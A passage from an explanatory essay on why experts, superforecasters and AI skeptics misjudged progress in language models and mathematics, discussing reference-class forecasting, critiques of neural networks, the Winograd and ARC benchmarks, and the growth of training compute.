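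Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already very ambitious, which might have led panelists to expect more progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panelists were choosing the closest match, so anyone expecting less could still choose "slow", and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. Progress in software and mathematics has since supported Murphy's view. By November 2026, the best models could complete week-long software tasks about half the time, and AI had solved famous open problems of a kind that the slow scenario left mostly to people.

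### Errors that remain when forecasters take care

Improvised answers are a good explanation for the 2022 survey, in which researchers predicted that AI would need years to do things it could already do. They also help explain why the 2016 survey looked accurate overall, since guessing five or ten years for most tasks happened to work well at the time. Improvising didn't consistently bias forecasts in one direction, as it made respondents too optimistic about folding laundry in 2016 and too pessimistic about answering questions in 2022.

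Survey wording and lack of effort can't explain the errors of people who were paid to forecast exact scores. Hypermind's forecasters knew which benchmark they were predicting, when the contest would end and how they would be scored. They gave a full probability distribution, so their answers didn't depend on whether a question asked for a date or a probability. They still expected far too little progress on MATH, as did Samotsvety, and Todd later made the same mistake on FrontierMath. These forecasters had considered beliefs about AI that were wrong about language and mathematics.

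## Judging the future of AI by its past

These forecasters based some of their beliefs on the history of AI. Earlier researchers had promised thinking machines within a few decades and failed to deliver, so it seemed sensible to discount the next promise. This is a form of reference-class forecasting, in which a forecaster predicts a new case from the record of similar past cases (the reference class).

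The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory behind the method, largely to correct optimism. People planning a project tend to imagine it going well and forget how long similar projects took. A forecaster using the method picks a set of similar cases, finds out how often or how quickly they succeeded (the base rate), and only then adjusts for what is different about the new case. A forecaster who was asked in 2016 when a machine would write a good essay might have picked past promises about AI, noted that most had come true late or not at all, and started from a distant date. They might then have moved that date a little closer because of the recent success of neural networks.

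A forecast based on past cases depends largely on which class of cases the forecaster chooses, and there is no agreed way to choose because every case belongs to many classes. An essay-writing machine could be classed with other AI promises, other software, other language-processing projects, or other tasks for neural networks trained with ever more computing power.

### How bad the record was

In 1954, a computer translated a few dozen Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words, and its developers expected to solve machine translation within a few years. In 1966, an American government committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding largely stopped. A 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill helped end government support for AI research at most British universities. Another of these collapses, known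 as AI winters, came in the late 1980s, when the market for specialized AI computers failed.

In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the famous predictions to their original sources and found that the record was more mixed than the field's reputation suggests. The most extravagant forecasts date from 1956 to 1973. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he expected a machine capable of this in about 1994. But one of the most quoted predictions, that a machine would match an average person within three to eight years, may have been made up. Life magazine attributed it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in a 1970 article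 that also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, and Minsky denied having said it.

Simon was probably forecasting human-level AI when he wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts this, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, if the machines are more useful elsewhere. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, quotes another passage from 1960, in which Simon predicts that machines will be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. This prediction is hard to read as anything but a forecast of human-level AI, and it was wrong.

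A 1972 survey is better evidence than famous quotations because it also includes people whose predictions did not become famous. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Only the first two groups, nearly six in ten respondents, were too optimistic.

According to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. One search for published predictions found only three individual predictions between 1971 and 1992. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, narrow programs that imitated a specialist's decisions. AI researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against that excitement.

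Haigh argues that the field didn't shrink in the 1970s. Membership of the leading computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Any funding cuts fell hardest on a few elite laboratories, whose members were the most likely to write memoirs. The rise in membership reflects interest rather than progress, so it doesn't show that the early forecasts were right. But Haigh also notes that over-optimistic predictions about computer graphics, databases and scientific computation were eventually met and surpassed. A forecaster who chose "promises about computing" as the reference class would have found a much better record.

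The over-optimism about human-level AI was therefore real, but it came mainly from one generation working with one family of methods. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized that era's programs, which followed rules written by people. Muehlhauser considers the critique largely correct. If Dreyfus was right about why those programs failed, their failure is much weaker evidence about networks that learn from examples.

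### What decades of failure imply

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, estimates the probability as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. Grilo used this formula as a benchmark for Metaculus. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of results never produces certainty.

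Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. The chance of success in the next year is 1/66, or about 1.5%. For the next five years, multiply the chances of failing each time:

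65/66 × 66/67 × 67/68 × 68/69 × 69/70 = 65/70 ≈ 0.93

That leaves about a 7% chance of success within five years. For the 16 years to 2036, the same calculation gives 20%.

After *n* failed years, the chance of success within another *m* years is *m*/(*n* + 1 + *m*), which reaches 50% after another *n* + 1 years. In 2016, after 60 failures, a forecaster using this rule would have predicted a 50% chance of success by 2077, whereas the 2016 survey's combined forecast for HLMI was 2061. For the high-school essay, the rule gives a 14% chance within ten years, while even the more cautious half of the researchers gave 25%. Researchers were more optimistic than someone who knew only that AI had failed every year since 1956.

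Davidson thought Laplace's rule made AGI look far too likely, since it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten. He replaced that first-year chance with 1 in 300, based loosely on several reference classes. One was a list of 11 ambitious scientific and technological projects that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. This lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%. Davidson meant the result as a starting point, to be combined with evidence about how close AI already was to AGI.

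### The same question with different classes

Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 15% when he counted increases in training compute instead of years, partly because he also gave weight to a later starting date. If compute is growing faster than it used to, the next few years contain more trials than the same number of past years did. By Davidson's figures, the compute used for the largest training run doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020. If each doubling counts as a trial and compute then doubled twice a year, the next five years would contain ten trials, and Laplace's rule would give 10/(59 + 1 + 10), or 14%. That is double the 7% from counting calendar years, but it is still low because the record contains only failures.

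The estimate changes much more if the class includes successes. Chess, image recognition, speech recognition and Go had all been difficult for decades before programs using far more computing power made rapid gains. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016. Four successes out of four give a chance of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%, that AI will succeed at the next such task. But anyone naming these four in 2019 would have chosen them because they had succeeded, and including speech recognition is generous, since Alexander dates that milestone to 2022. Adding four tasks that AI had not mastered by 2019, such as top-level StarCraft, Angry Birds, folding laundry and translation, lowers the estimate to 50%.

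Neither figure comes with a date, so a forecaster could class chess as either a broken promise or a triumph of computing power. Simon's ten-year prediction had failed by 1967, but computers succeeded thirty years later.

New benchmarks form a reference class with much shorter timescales. After Hypermind's forecasters had missed the jump on MATH from 6.9% to 50.3%, one of Steinhardt's readers suggested checking how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The two jumps are very similar, but LAMBADA was a single example chosen after the MATH result was known. If a forecaster had instead examined ten benchmarks and found only one such jump, Laplace's rule would still have given a 2/12 chance of another, or 17%, far more than Hypermind's forecasters allowed.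 The reader also pointed out that researchers had tried few models on MATH, which was a reason to consider a wide range of scores.

### Base rates in the XPT and LEAP

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects the reasons that teams in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts. One team said that some members were projecting from recent models, while others took "the long view", noting about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed to allow for difficulties. Another team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism", and several mentioned failed predictions by Kurzweil.

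Hadshar doesn't separate the superforecasters' reasons from the experts', but the superforecasters' forecasts are more consistent with judging AI by its long history. One question asked when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

Some teams used more recent history and drew conflicting conclusions. One noted that machine-learning research had lately been reaching milestones faster than expected. Another discounted Metaculus's forecasts because an analysis had reportedly found them too optimistic about technology. If that analysis was the July 2021 one described in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), its evidence was weak and inconclusive.

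According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), many panelists who gave low probabilities on the Millennium Prize question reasoned the same way, pointing out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution within five years is 1 − (24/25)⁵, or about 18%. Davidson cites a different base rate, a chance of about 1 in 170 per year that mathematicians will settle a given notable open conjecture. For the six remaining problems over five years, that gives about 16%. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was close to both, at 20%, though this may be a coincidence, since panelists gave many reasons for their forecasts. Both base rates describe people working without capable AI, so they can't show how much AI would add.

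Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, describes his method in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He checks the question's wording, finds a base rate, looks for a trend, and then imagines that his forecast has failed and asks why. On the Millennium question, he noticed that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognizes a solution only after it has been published for at least two years, so he gave just 2% for 2027. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, so the institute can't recognize it before late 2028. As the question is worded, low forecasts for 2027 will probably be correct, even though the proof came much sooner than most panelists expected.

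For 2030, Mayland gave 40%, about twice the panel's median. The biggest influence on his forecast was a statement by an insider, not a base rate. In early 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. OpenAI solved one first, about 20 months later. But insiders disagreed. In June 2025, the Clay Institute's president said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of the problems. Mayland had to judge whom to believe, and he could not have done that from a table of past solutions.

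### Why the method suits politics better

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. Many of these were about whether a dramatic event, such as a leader losing office or a war breaking out, would happen within a few months. Most such events don't happen in so short a time, and there are many comparable past cases, so "probably not" is a good starting point.

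Work on a technology accumulates. A year in which nobody builds a good translation program still leaves behind faster chips, more digital text and better training methods, so the next attempt starts from a stronger position. Laplace's rule assumes that the unknown chance of success is the same every year, so its estimate of that chance falls with each failure. If better tools are raising the real chance each year, the rule will give its lowest estimate just before a breakthrough. Psychologists have also found that people who are too optimistic about their own projects tend to overestimate how long other people's will take, so a method designed to correct planners' optimism may make outsiders' forecasts worse.

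The case for starting from the status quo is still strong outside AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT's 38 resolved questions, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or a rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Forecasters expected too much change on hydrogen and carbon removal. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

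Only four of the 38 questions were about AI test scores, so a forecasting rule can do well on the whole set even if it fails badly on AI. The superforecasters' first answers on MATH, for instance, were close to a forecast of no change and far too low.

Many technologies arrive later than predicted, and it is plausible that most do, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score and seldom state how confident the forecasters were.

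### When to abandon a reference class

A forecaster can use several classes at once and change how much weight each one gets. Davidson does this by favoring the models that were least surprised by the record so far. Suppose that in 2016 a forecaster gives 80% weight to a class in which a language milestone has a 10% chance of arriving within a few years, and 20% weight to a class in which the chance is 50%. If the milestone arrives, the weights change in the ratio

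0.8 × 0.1 : 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08 : 0.10

The faster class now has 56% of the weight, and a second, independent success would raise it to 86%. If the first milestone had been missed, the slower class would have risen to 88%. Two surprises can therefore outweigh a fairly strong belief in slow progress, as long as they don't both come from the same advance.

A reference class also deserves less weight when the cause of its past failures has changed, and that change was visible before 2020. Most of the famous broken promises concerned programs with hand-written rules, while the leading language systems of the late 2010s learned from text. The leap on LAMBADA had also already happened, and machine translation passed Metaculus's threshold in 2018, well before its forecasters expected. GPT-2 followed a few months later.

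There were also good reasons for caution. Some early AI researchers had believed that a machine able to master chess would reveal the core of human thought, but chess programs turned out to be good only at chess. More recently, all four of Brundage's wrong forecasts for 2017 had been too optimistic. But unlike a chess program, GPT-2 had picked up several skills that nobody had trained it for. In 2019, that justified forecasting a much wider range of outcomes for language, but not confidence that progress would be as fast as it was.

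By the time of the XPT in 2022, forecasters had also seen GPT-3, and had just seen Minerva raise the MATH record sevenfold. Those who still relied on 75 years of failed predictions were giving more weight to the programs of the 1960s than to Minerva.

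## The belief that neural networks lacked an essential ingredient

Some researchers also had a technical reason for doubt, which was that they thought using language requires an ingredient neural networks lacked, such as rules for handling symbols, contact with the physical world, a model of cause and effect, or built-in knowledge. They expected a network trained only to predict text to learn how words go together without acquiring that ingredient. More text and larger networks would help it imitate human writing, but progress would stall on tasks that required more than imitation.

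This was a respectable argument. It explained how one model could write a fluent paragraph and then miscount three trophies, and it led its supporters to weaknesses that enthusiasts had overlooked. But it combined a claim about understanding with a prediction about performance, and benchmark scores can disprove only the prediction, because a model might pass every test people set it without ever grasping what a word means.

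### What the skeptics wrote

*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) lists ten weaknesses of neural networks with many layers and suggests that the method "may well be approaching a wall". Much of the case rests on experiments from 1997, in which Marcus trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then repeated some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14. A person would have seen the rule at once. Marcus concluded that networks can fill the gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them, and that the much larger networks of 2018 had the same defect.

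Newer evidence supported this view. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus also thought deep learning was little help with common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. He proposed combining neural networks with other methods, an idea he developed further in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020).

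GPT-2 allowed a more direct test of Marcus's view that experience alone could not produce intelligence. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, he describes the model as nearly a blank slate, with no built-in grammar or notion of space, time or objects. If experience alone were enough, training on 40 gigabytes of text should have produced considerable intelligence. GPT-2 wrote fluently and usually kept to its subject, but when Marcus described two trophies on a table and then added another, it gave the total as five. It was about 20.6% accurate on his pilot benchmark. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had said that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus answered that "prediction does not equal understanding", and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

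OpenAI introduced GPT-3 a few months later. Marcus and Davis (2020) report in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that a hundred times more training data had helped "only a bit". In one of their stories, a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice containing a teaspoon of grape juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person died. It gave the right answer when given the same story as a multiple-choice question. Marcus and Davis did not accept this as a defense, because a user can't know in advance which wording will work. Their sample was small because OpenAI had not given them access and a colleague had to run the tests for them.

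In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no amount of text could, even in principle, teach a language model meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding means working out *i* from *e*. In their view, a language model cannot learn to do this because it is trained only on the expressions.

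They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict what the islanders will type. It can take over one side of a casual chat without arousing suspicion. But when an islander chased by a bear asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "sticks" with any object. The paper won its conference's prize for the best paper on that year's theme, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, so this was not a fringe position.

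Bender and Koller were mainly concerned with understanding, but they also made predictions about performance. They argued that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, however much text it had. In an appendix, they report that GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They considered the problem beyond any system trained only to predict text.

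Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought a different ingredient was missing. In *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun argue that a system trained on language alone will never reach human-level understanding, because much of what people know isn't in words. The Decoder quotes their view that such models would fall short "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) listed world models, memory, reasoning and planning among the missing parts, and pointed out that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours.

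LeCun does not share Marcus's doubts about learning by prediction. In an interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains the hope that a system trained to predict will come to understand the underlying structure of its data. He objects to relying on text and has concentrated on video, although he says that learning from video has turned out to be much harder.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

One well-known test was supposed to detect the missing ingredient. In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a set of puzzles about pronouns, named after an example by the AI researcher Terry Winograd. In the most famous one, a trophy won't go into a suitcase "because it is too large", and the solver has to work out what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" changes the answer to the suitcase.

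Levesque paired the sentences to defeat shortcuts. Because the two sentences differ by only a word or two, any trick that ignores those words, such as always choosing the nearest noun, gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so such tricks score 50% on average. Levesque also excluded puzzles that word associations could solve, such as whether a racecar or a school bus "was going so fast". People get about 95% right. Levesque and his collaborators thought a machine could match them only by using common sense about containers, gratitude, parties and much else.

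*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened next. Marcus and two of the people who developed the test with Levesque co-wrote the paper. The table combines its figures with GPT-2's score and one from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), which describes the 2018 result as the first better than chance.

| Date | Best score reported | Test |
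|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | Contest with 60 similar problems from published writing |
| 2018 | 57.1% | Original puzzles |
| February 2019 | 70.7% | Original puzzles (GPT-2) |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | 273 of the original puzzles |
| June 2019 | 89.0% | A version with previously unreleased puzzles |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | 273 of the original puzzles |

Most of the rise came within one year. Six systems had entered the 2016 contest, and most relied on hand-coded knowledge that covered only the published examples. The best systems of 2019 were large language models with extra training on similar pronoun problems. Nobody ran the contest again, which probably explains why Metaculus could not settle its question about the 2019/2020 edition. Metaculus forecasters had predicted a best score of 88.7%, close to what models achieved outside any contest.

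Yanai Elazar and co-authors suggested that the high scores came from lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and help from the enormous training data. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models fell considerably. But the clues can explain only a small part of the result. Another group had found that 37 of the 273 puzzles could be solved by simple associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs repair. People repair roofs more often than trees, so "it" is probably the roof. A model that solved all 37 would still have to solve 209 of the other 236, or 89%, to reach 90.1% overall. Memorized answers are also a poor explanation for the June 2019 score, because the puzzles in that test had not been released before.

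Kocijan and colleagues concede that the Winograd Schema Challenge was easy for people and easy to grade but did not measure common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people use it to do so. Language models' success went against their "expectations and predictions", though the researchers still saw little evidence that these models could reason consistently about everyday life.

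Some critics had predicted this. In a 2011 email to Ernest Davis, Hofstadter wrote that clever engineers would beat the challenge "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to score far above chance. Language models later astonished Hofstadter, but he had made a good forecast about this test by separating performance from understanding.

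### What language researchers believed in 2022

Skepticism about scale remained common after the Winograd result. In May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people working on natural language processing (NLP) for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). The results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of those who had published at least two papers with the field's main association in the previous three years.

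Only 17% of the survey's respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. This was the survey's largest gap between actual and predicted opinion.

Half the respondents thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar or word senses, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. And 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Michael and colleagues found this particularly surprising because the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't seem to take such inspiration.

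Researchers therefore thought their field was evenly split over whether scaling would be enough, when most of them doubted it. The sample may be biased, since 58% of respondents were in the United States and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. But correcting for even a considerable bias would be unlikely to turn 17% into a majority.

The figure is weaker evidence about forecasts. The statement was extreme, and a researcher could reject it while expecting a machine to write good essays within a year. The survey also included no question about dates, so it can't show whether the people who doubted scaling were the ones who predicted slow progress. Views about understanding didn't determine views about scaling. When respondents were asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, 51% said yes, three times as many as thought scaling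 would be enough.

### Why a missing ingredient did not set a ceiling

The skeptics' argument supports a forecast only if the task requires the ingredient, the network lacks it, and nobody finds a way to supply it before the forecast date. A skeptic could therefore be right about how networks work and still get the forecast wrong.

The Winograd puzzles showed that a task can require less than its designers think. A task may also require less generalizing when a model has seen more data. The networks in Marcus's number experiment failed on odd numbers because they had never seen one. A model trained on a large part of the web will meet far fewer questions that are unlike anything in its training, so its weakness in generalizing may seldom matter when it writes an essay. Marcus wrote in 2018 that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. How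 far networks could improve before progress stalled therefore depended on how much data and computing power companies would use, which nobody could work out from the argument that networks lacked an essential mechanism.

Text also contained more than Bender and Koller's argument allowed for. They imagined a model trained on all public Java code, and argued that it could not learn to run a program because it would never see what programs do. But they conceded that public code includes unit tests, which specify the result a program should give for a particular input, and that a suitably designed learner might pick up some meaning from those. Ordinary text likewise includes sums with their answers. In 2022, Minerva, which was trained only to predict text, correctly answered half the MATH problems, many of which need harder arithmetic than three plus five. Either a pure language model can do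 arithmetic, or the text on the web is not "pure form" and the argument doesn't apply to the models that companies were building.

Bender and Koller also considered whether the octopus could keep up its deception indefinitely. They thought it would have to memorize infinitely many replies, because people keep having new things to say. But a model can also learn a procedure that works on cases it has never seen. Such a model isn't limited to replies it has memorized, though whether this counts as understanding is debatable.

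Skeptics also tended to read too much into failures. In 2018, models did no better than guessing on a version of the Winograd puzzles that asked whether one sentence followed from another. Kocijan and co-workers turned the same items back into questions about pronouns and found that models did much better. Similarly, GPT-3 failed the grape-juice story with one wording and succeeded with another. A failed attempt shows that a model is unreliable, as Marcus and Davis argued, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, and even weaker evidence that the next model will lack it.

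In *My Bet*, Alexander describes a cycle in which a critic, usually Marcus, lists simple tasks that a new model fails and argues that they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right, but saw no sign that the underlying problem had gone away. Both men could be right, but someone forecasting which tasks AI would do next year would have done better to follow Alexander.

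### Whether the later additions prove the skeptics right

The leading models of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Todd attributes recent progress to more training on text, reinforcement learning, more computing power at the time of answering, and software that lets models act as agents. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Extra computing power lets a model write out and check a long chain of reasoning before it replies. An agent can use tools, for example by running a program and reading the output.

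Skeptics can reply that these additions support their point. A neural network that uses a programming language or a proof checker combines learned patterns with exact rules for handling symbols, much as Marcus recommended. Running a program also supplies the link between code and its results that was missing from Bender and Koller's Java example. Companies would have had little reason to add anything else if scale alone had been enough.

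This reply is somewhat persuasive as an account of how AI improved, but it doesn't justify the forecasts. A missing ingredient implies slow progress only if it will take a long time to add. Engineers made these additions in a few years, to the same kind of network. Most were further training or general-purpose software, not the explicit grammar that half of the 2022 respondents thought necessary.

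"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported in 2021 that scores on its benchmark were rising very slowly with model size. If that continued, it said in a passage quoted by Planned Obsolescence, substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just scale. This diagnosis was correct, since Minerva relied on extra mathematical text and step-by-step reasoning as well as size. But Minerva arrived only about a year and a half after the benchmark, sooner than the slow trend had suggested.

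### ARC and the skeptics' later predictions

François Chollet, then at Google, designed a test that was harder to pass just by learning from text. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or factual knowledge, only basic notions such as objects, numbers and space, and each is supposed to be new to the solver. ARC is therefore fairer than the Winograd puzzles as a test of Marcus's claim that networks can't go beyond their training.

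For some years, ARC supported the skeptics. After a three-month public contest in 2020, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) concluded that the challenge "remains wide open". But by early 2026, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best models had nearly reached human scores on the original version, though they needed an estimated 20 to 40 times as much effort as people. The survey also found that neither learned patterns nor explicit rules were enough alone, and that the best approaches combined them with an efficient search for solutions. This finding supports the skeptics' account of mechanism more than it supports any forecast that AI would keep failing.

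Two harder versions followed. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the puzzle format, and *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that scores on it nearly doubled between some model releases. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive environments without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all the environments, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026.

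That gap is striking, but it doesn't show that progress has stalled. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers' report, explains that they design every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A low score at launch means they have found a current weakness, and the first version shows such a weakness can disappear. The March figure also predates most of the models released in 2026, so by December it may be badly out of date.

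ARC covers only one kind of abstraction. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that visual puzzles mostly test abstraction from what a person can see, while science and mathematics depend on abstract concepts. If so, a poor ARC score is weak evidence of whether a model can prove theorems, and doing well on ARC would not establish general intelligence.

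Marcus's own record is harder to judge, because many of his claims have no date. "May well be approaching a wall" could describe a slowdown in 2019 or 2039. He was clearly wrong to call Schmidt's 2025 forecast about open mathematical problems "pure fantasy", since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem 14 months after the forecast. Todd adds that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. One mistake doesn't establish a track record, but this one concerned the kind of abstract reasoning that Marcus had long thought neural networks couldn't do without help.

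LeCun's prediction has not been settled and may never be. Even the best models do worse than people on open-ended work, and the driving and table-clearing in his slides are tasks for robots. But the claim he made with Browning was about systems trained on language alone, and the leading systems now learn from much more than that, so the claim would not be disproved if one of them reached human-level understanding.

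Aaronson complains of a "shell game" in which people insist that AI will never do something, then deny having said so once it does. The complaint is fair when a skeptic predicted failure and changed the test afterward, but it doesn't apply to Hofstadter, who explained in advance, in a 2011 email, why success on the Winograd puzzles would not show understanding.

### Criticisms that still hold

The criticism that models are unreliable has held up best. In early 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the limit was only about three hours even in April, according to Todd. Models have become far more capable since Marcus and Davis wrote about GPT-3, but users still can't be sure which attempts will fail.

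A model's unreliability matters much less when its answers are easy to check. A proof checker can reject thousands of bad attempts and keep the one that works, which helps to explain how models that still make simple mistakes could prove major theorems. Unreliability matters more in advice, management and other work that no program can grade. A skeptic who knew in 2020 that models would remain unreliable might reasonably have expected research mathematics to be among the last fields where models would succeed, because one wrong step ruins a proof.

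Models' abilities are also more uneven than people's. Skill at one task predicts skill at similar tasks much less reliably in AI than in people, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. The essay quotes Sutskever, who had once equated perfect prediction with understanding, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Marcus had reached a similar conclusion from his experiments in 1997.

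Marcus's complaint that neural networks need too much data has also held up. A language model still trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But this limits performance only when the data or the money runs out, and companies were willing to use much more data and spend much more money than most forecasters expected.

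## Misjudging compute, spending and the shape of progress

A forecast of what language models will do depends on three estimates: how much computing power companies will buy to train them, how far the models' prediction error will fall as a result, and what a model with that error will be able to do. A survey respondent who names a year for machine translation makes all three, perhaps without noticing, and a wrong year doesn't reveal which estimate was wrong. Researchers had measured the relation between computing power and error fairly well by the start of 2020. Forecasters still badly underestimated spending in 2022, and predicting abilities from error remains hard.

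### The growth of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published by OpenAI in 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. It had doubled every 3.4 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled only about every two years, in line with improvements in computer chips. Growth sped up mainly because researchers found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

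Growth has since been slower but still very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in compute for the leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, compute grows more than 15,000-fold in six years, compared with the eightfold growth a forecaster would have expected from the old two-year doubling.

Few academics could see this growth in their own work. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* points out that OpenAI's figures describe only the best-funded projects, not the computing power available to a typical talented researcher. Many of the decade's most influential ideas had also taken very little compute to test. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and its successors, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per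 second for a day). AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860, roughly 20,000 times as much. A university researcher could reasonably conclude that the field was short of ideas rather than computing power.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MATH benchmark. The team trained its own models on eight chips, for less than a day each. It could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's online service, which did not allow training on a large collection of mathematical text. Google later trained one of its own models on such a collection, and the model's performance improved dramatically.

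If researchers missed the trend because they didn't know how much companies were spending, those in industry should have forecast better than academics. LEAP found no clear difference between the two groups, but it began in 2025, when companies' AI spending was widely reported. It therefore can't show whether industry researchers had an advantage in 2016 or 2019, when most academics had little reason to know what a large training run cost.

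### What forecasters expected companies to spend

In the XPT, a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters predicted how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups' median forecasts for 2030 were only around $100 million to $180 million.

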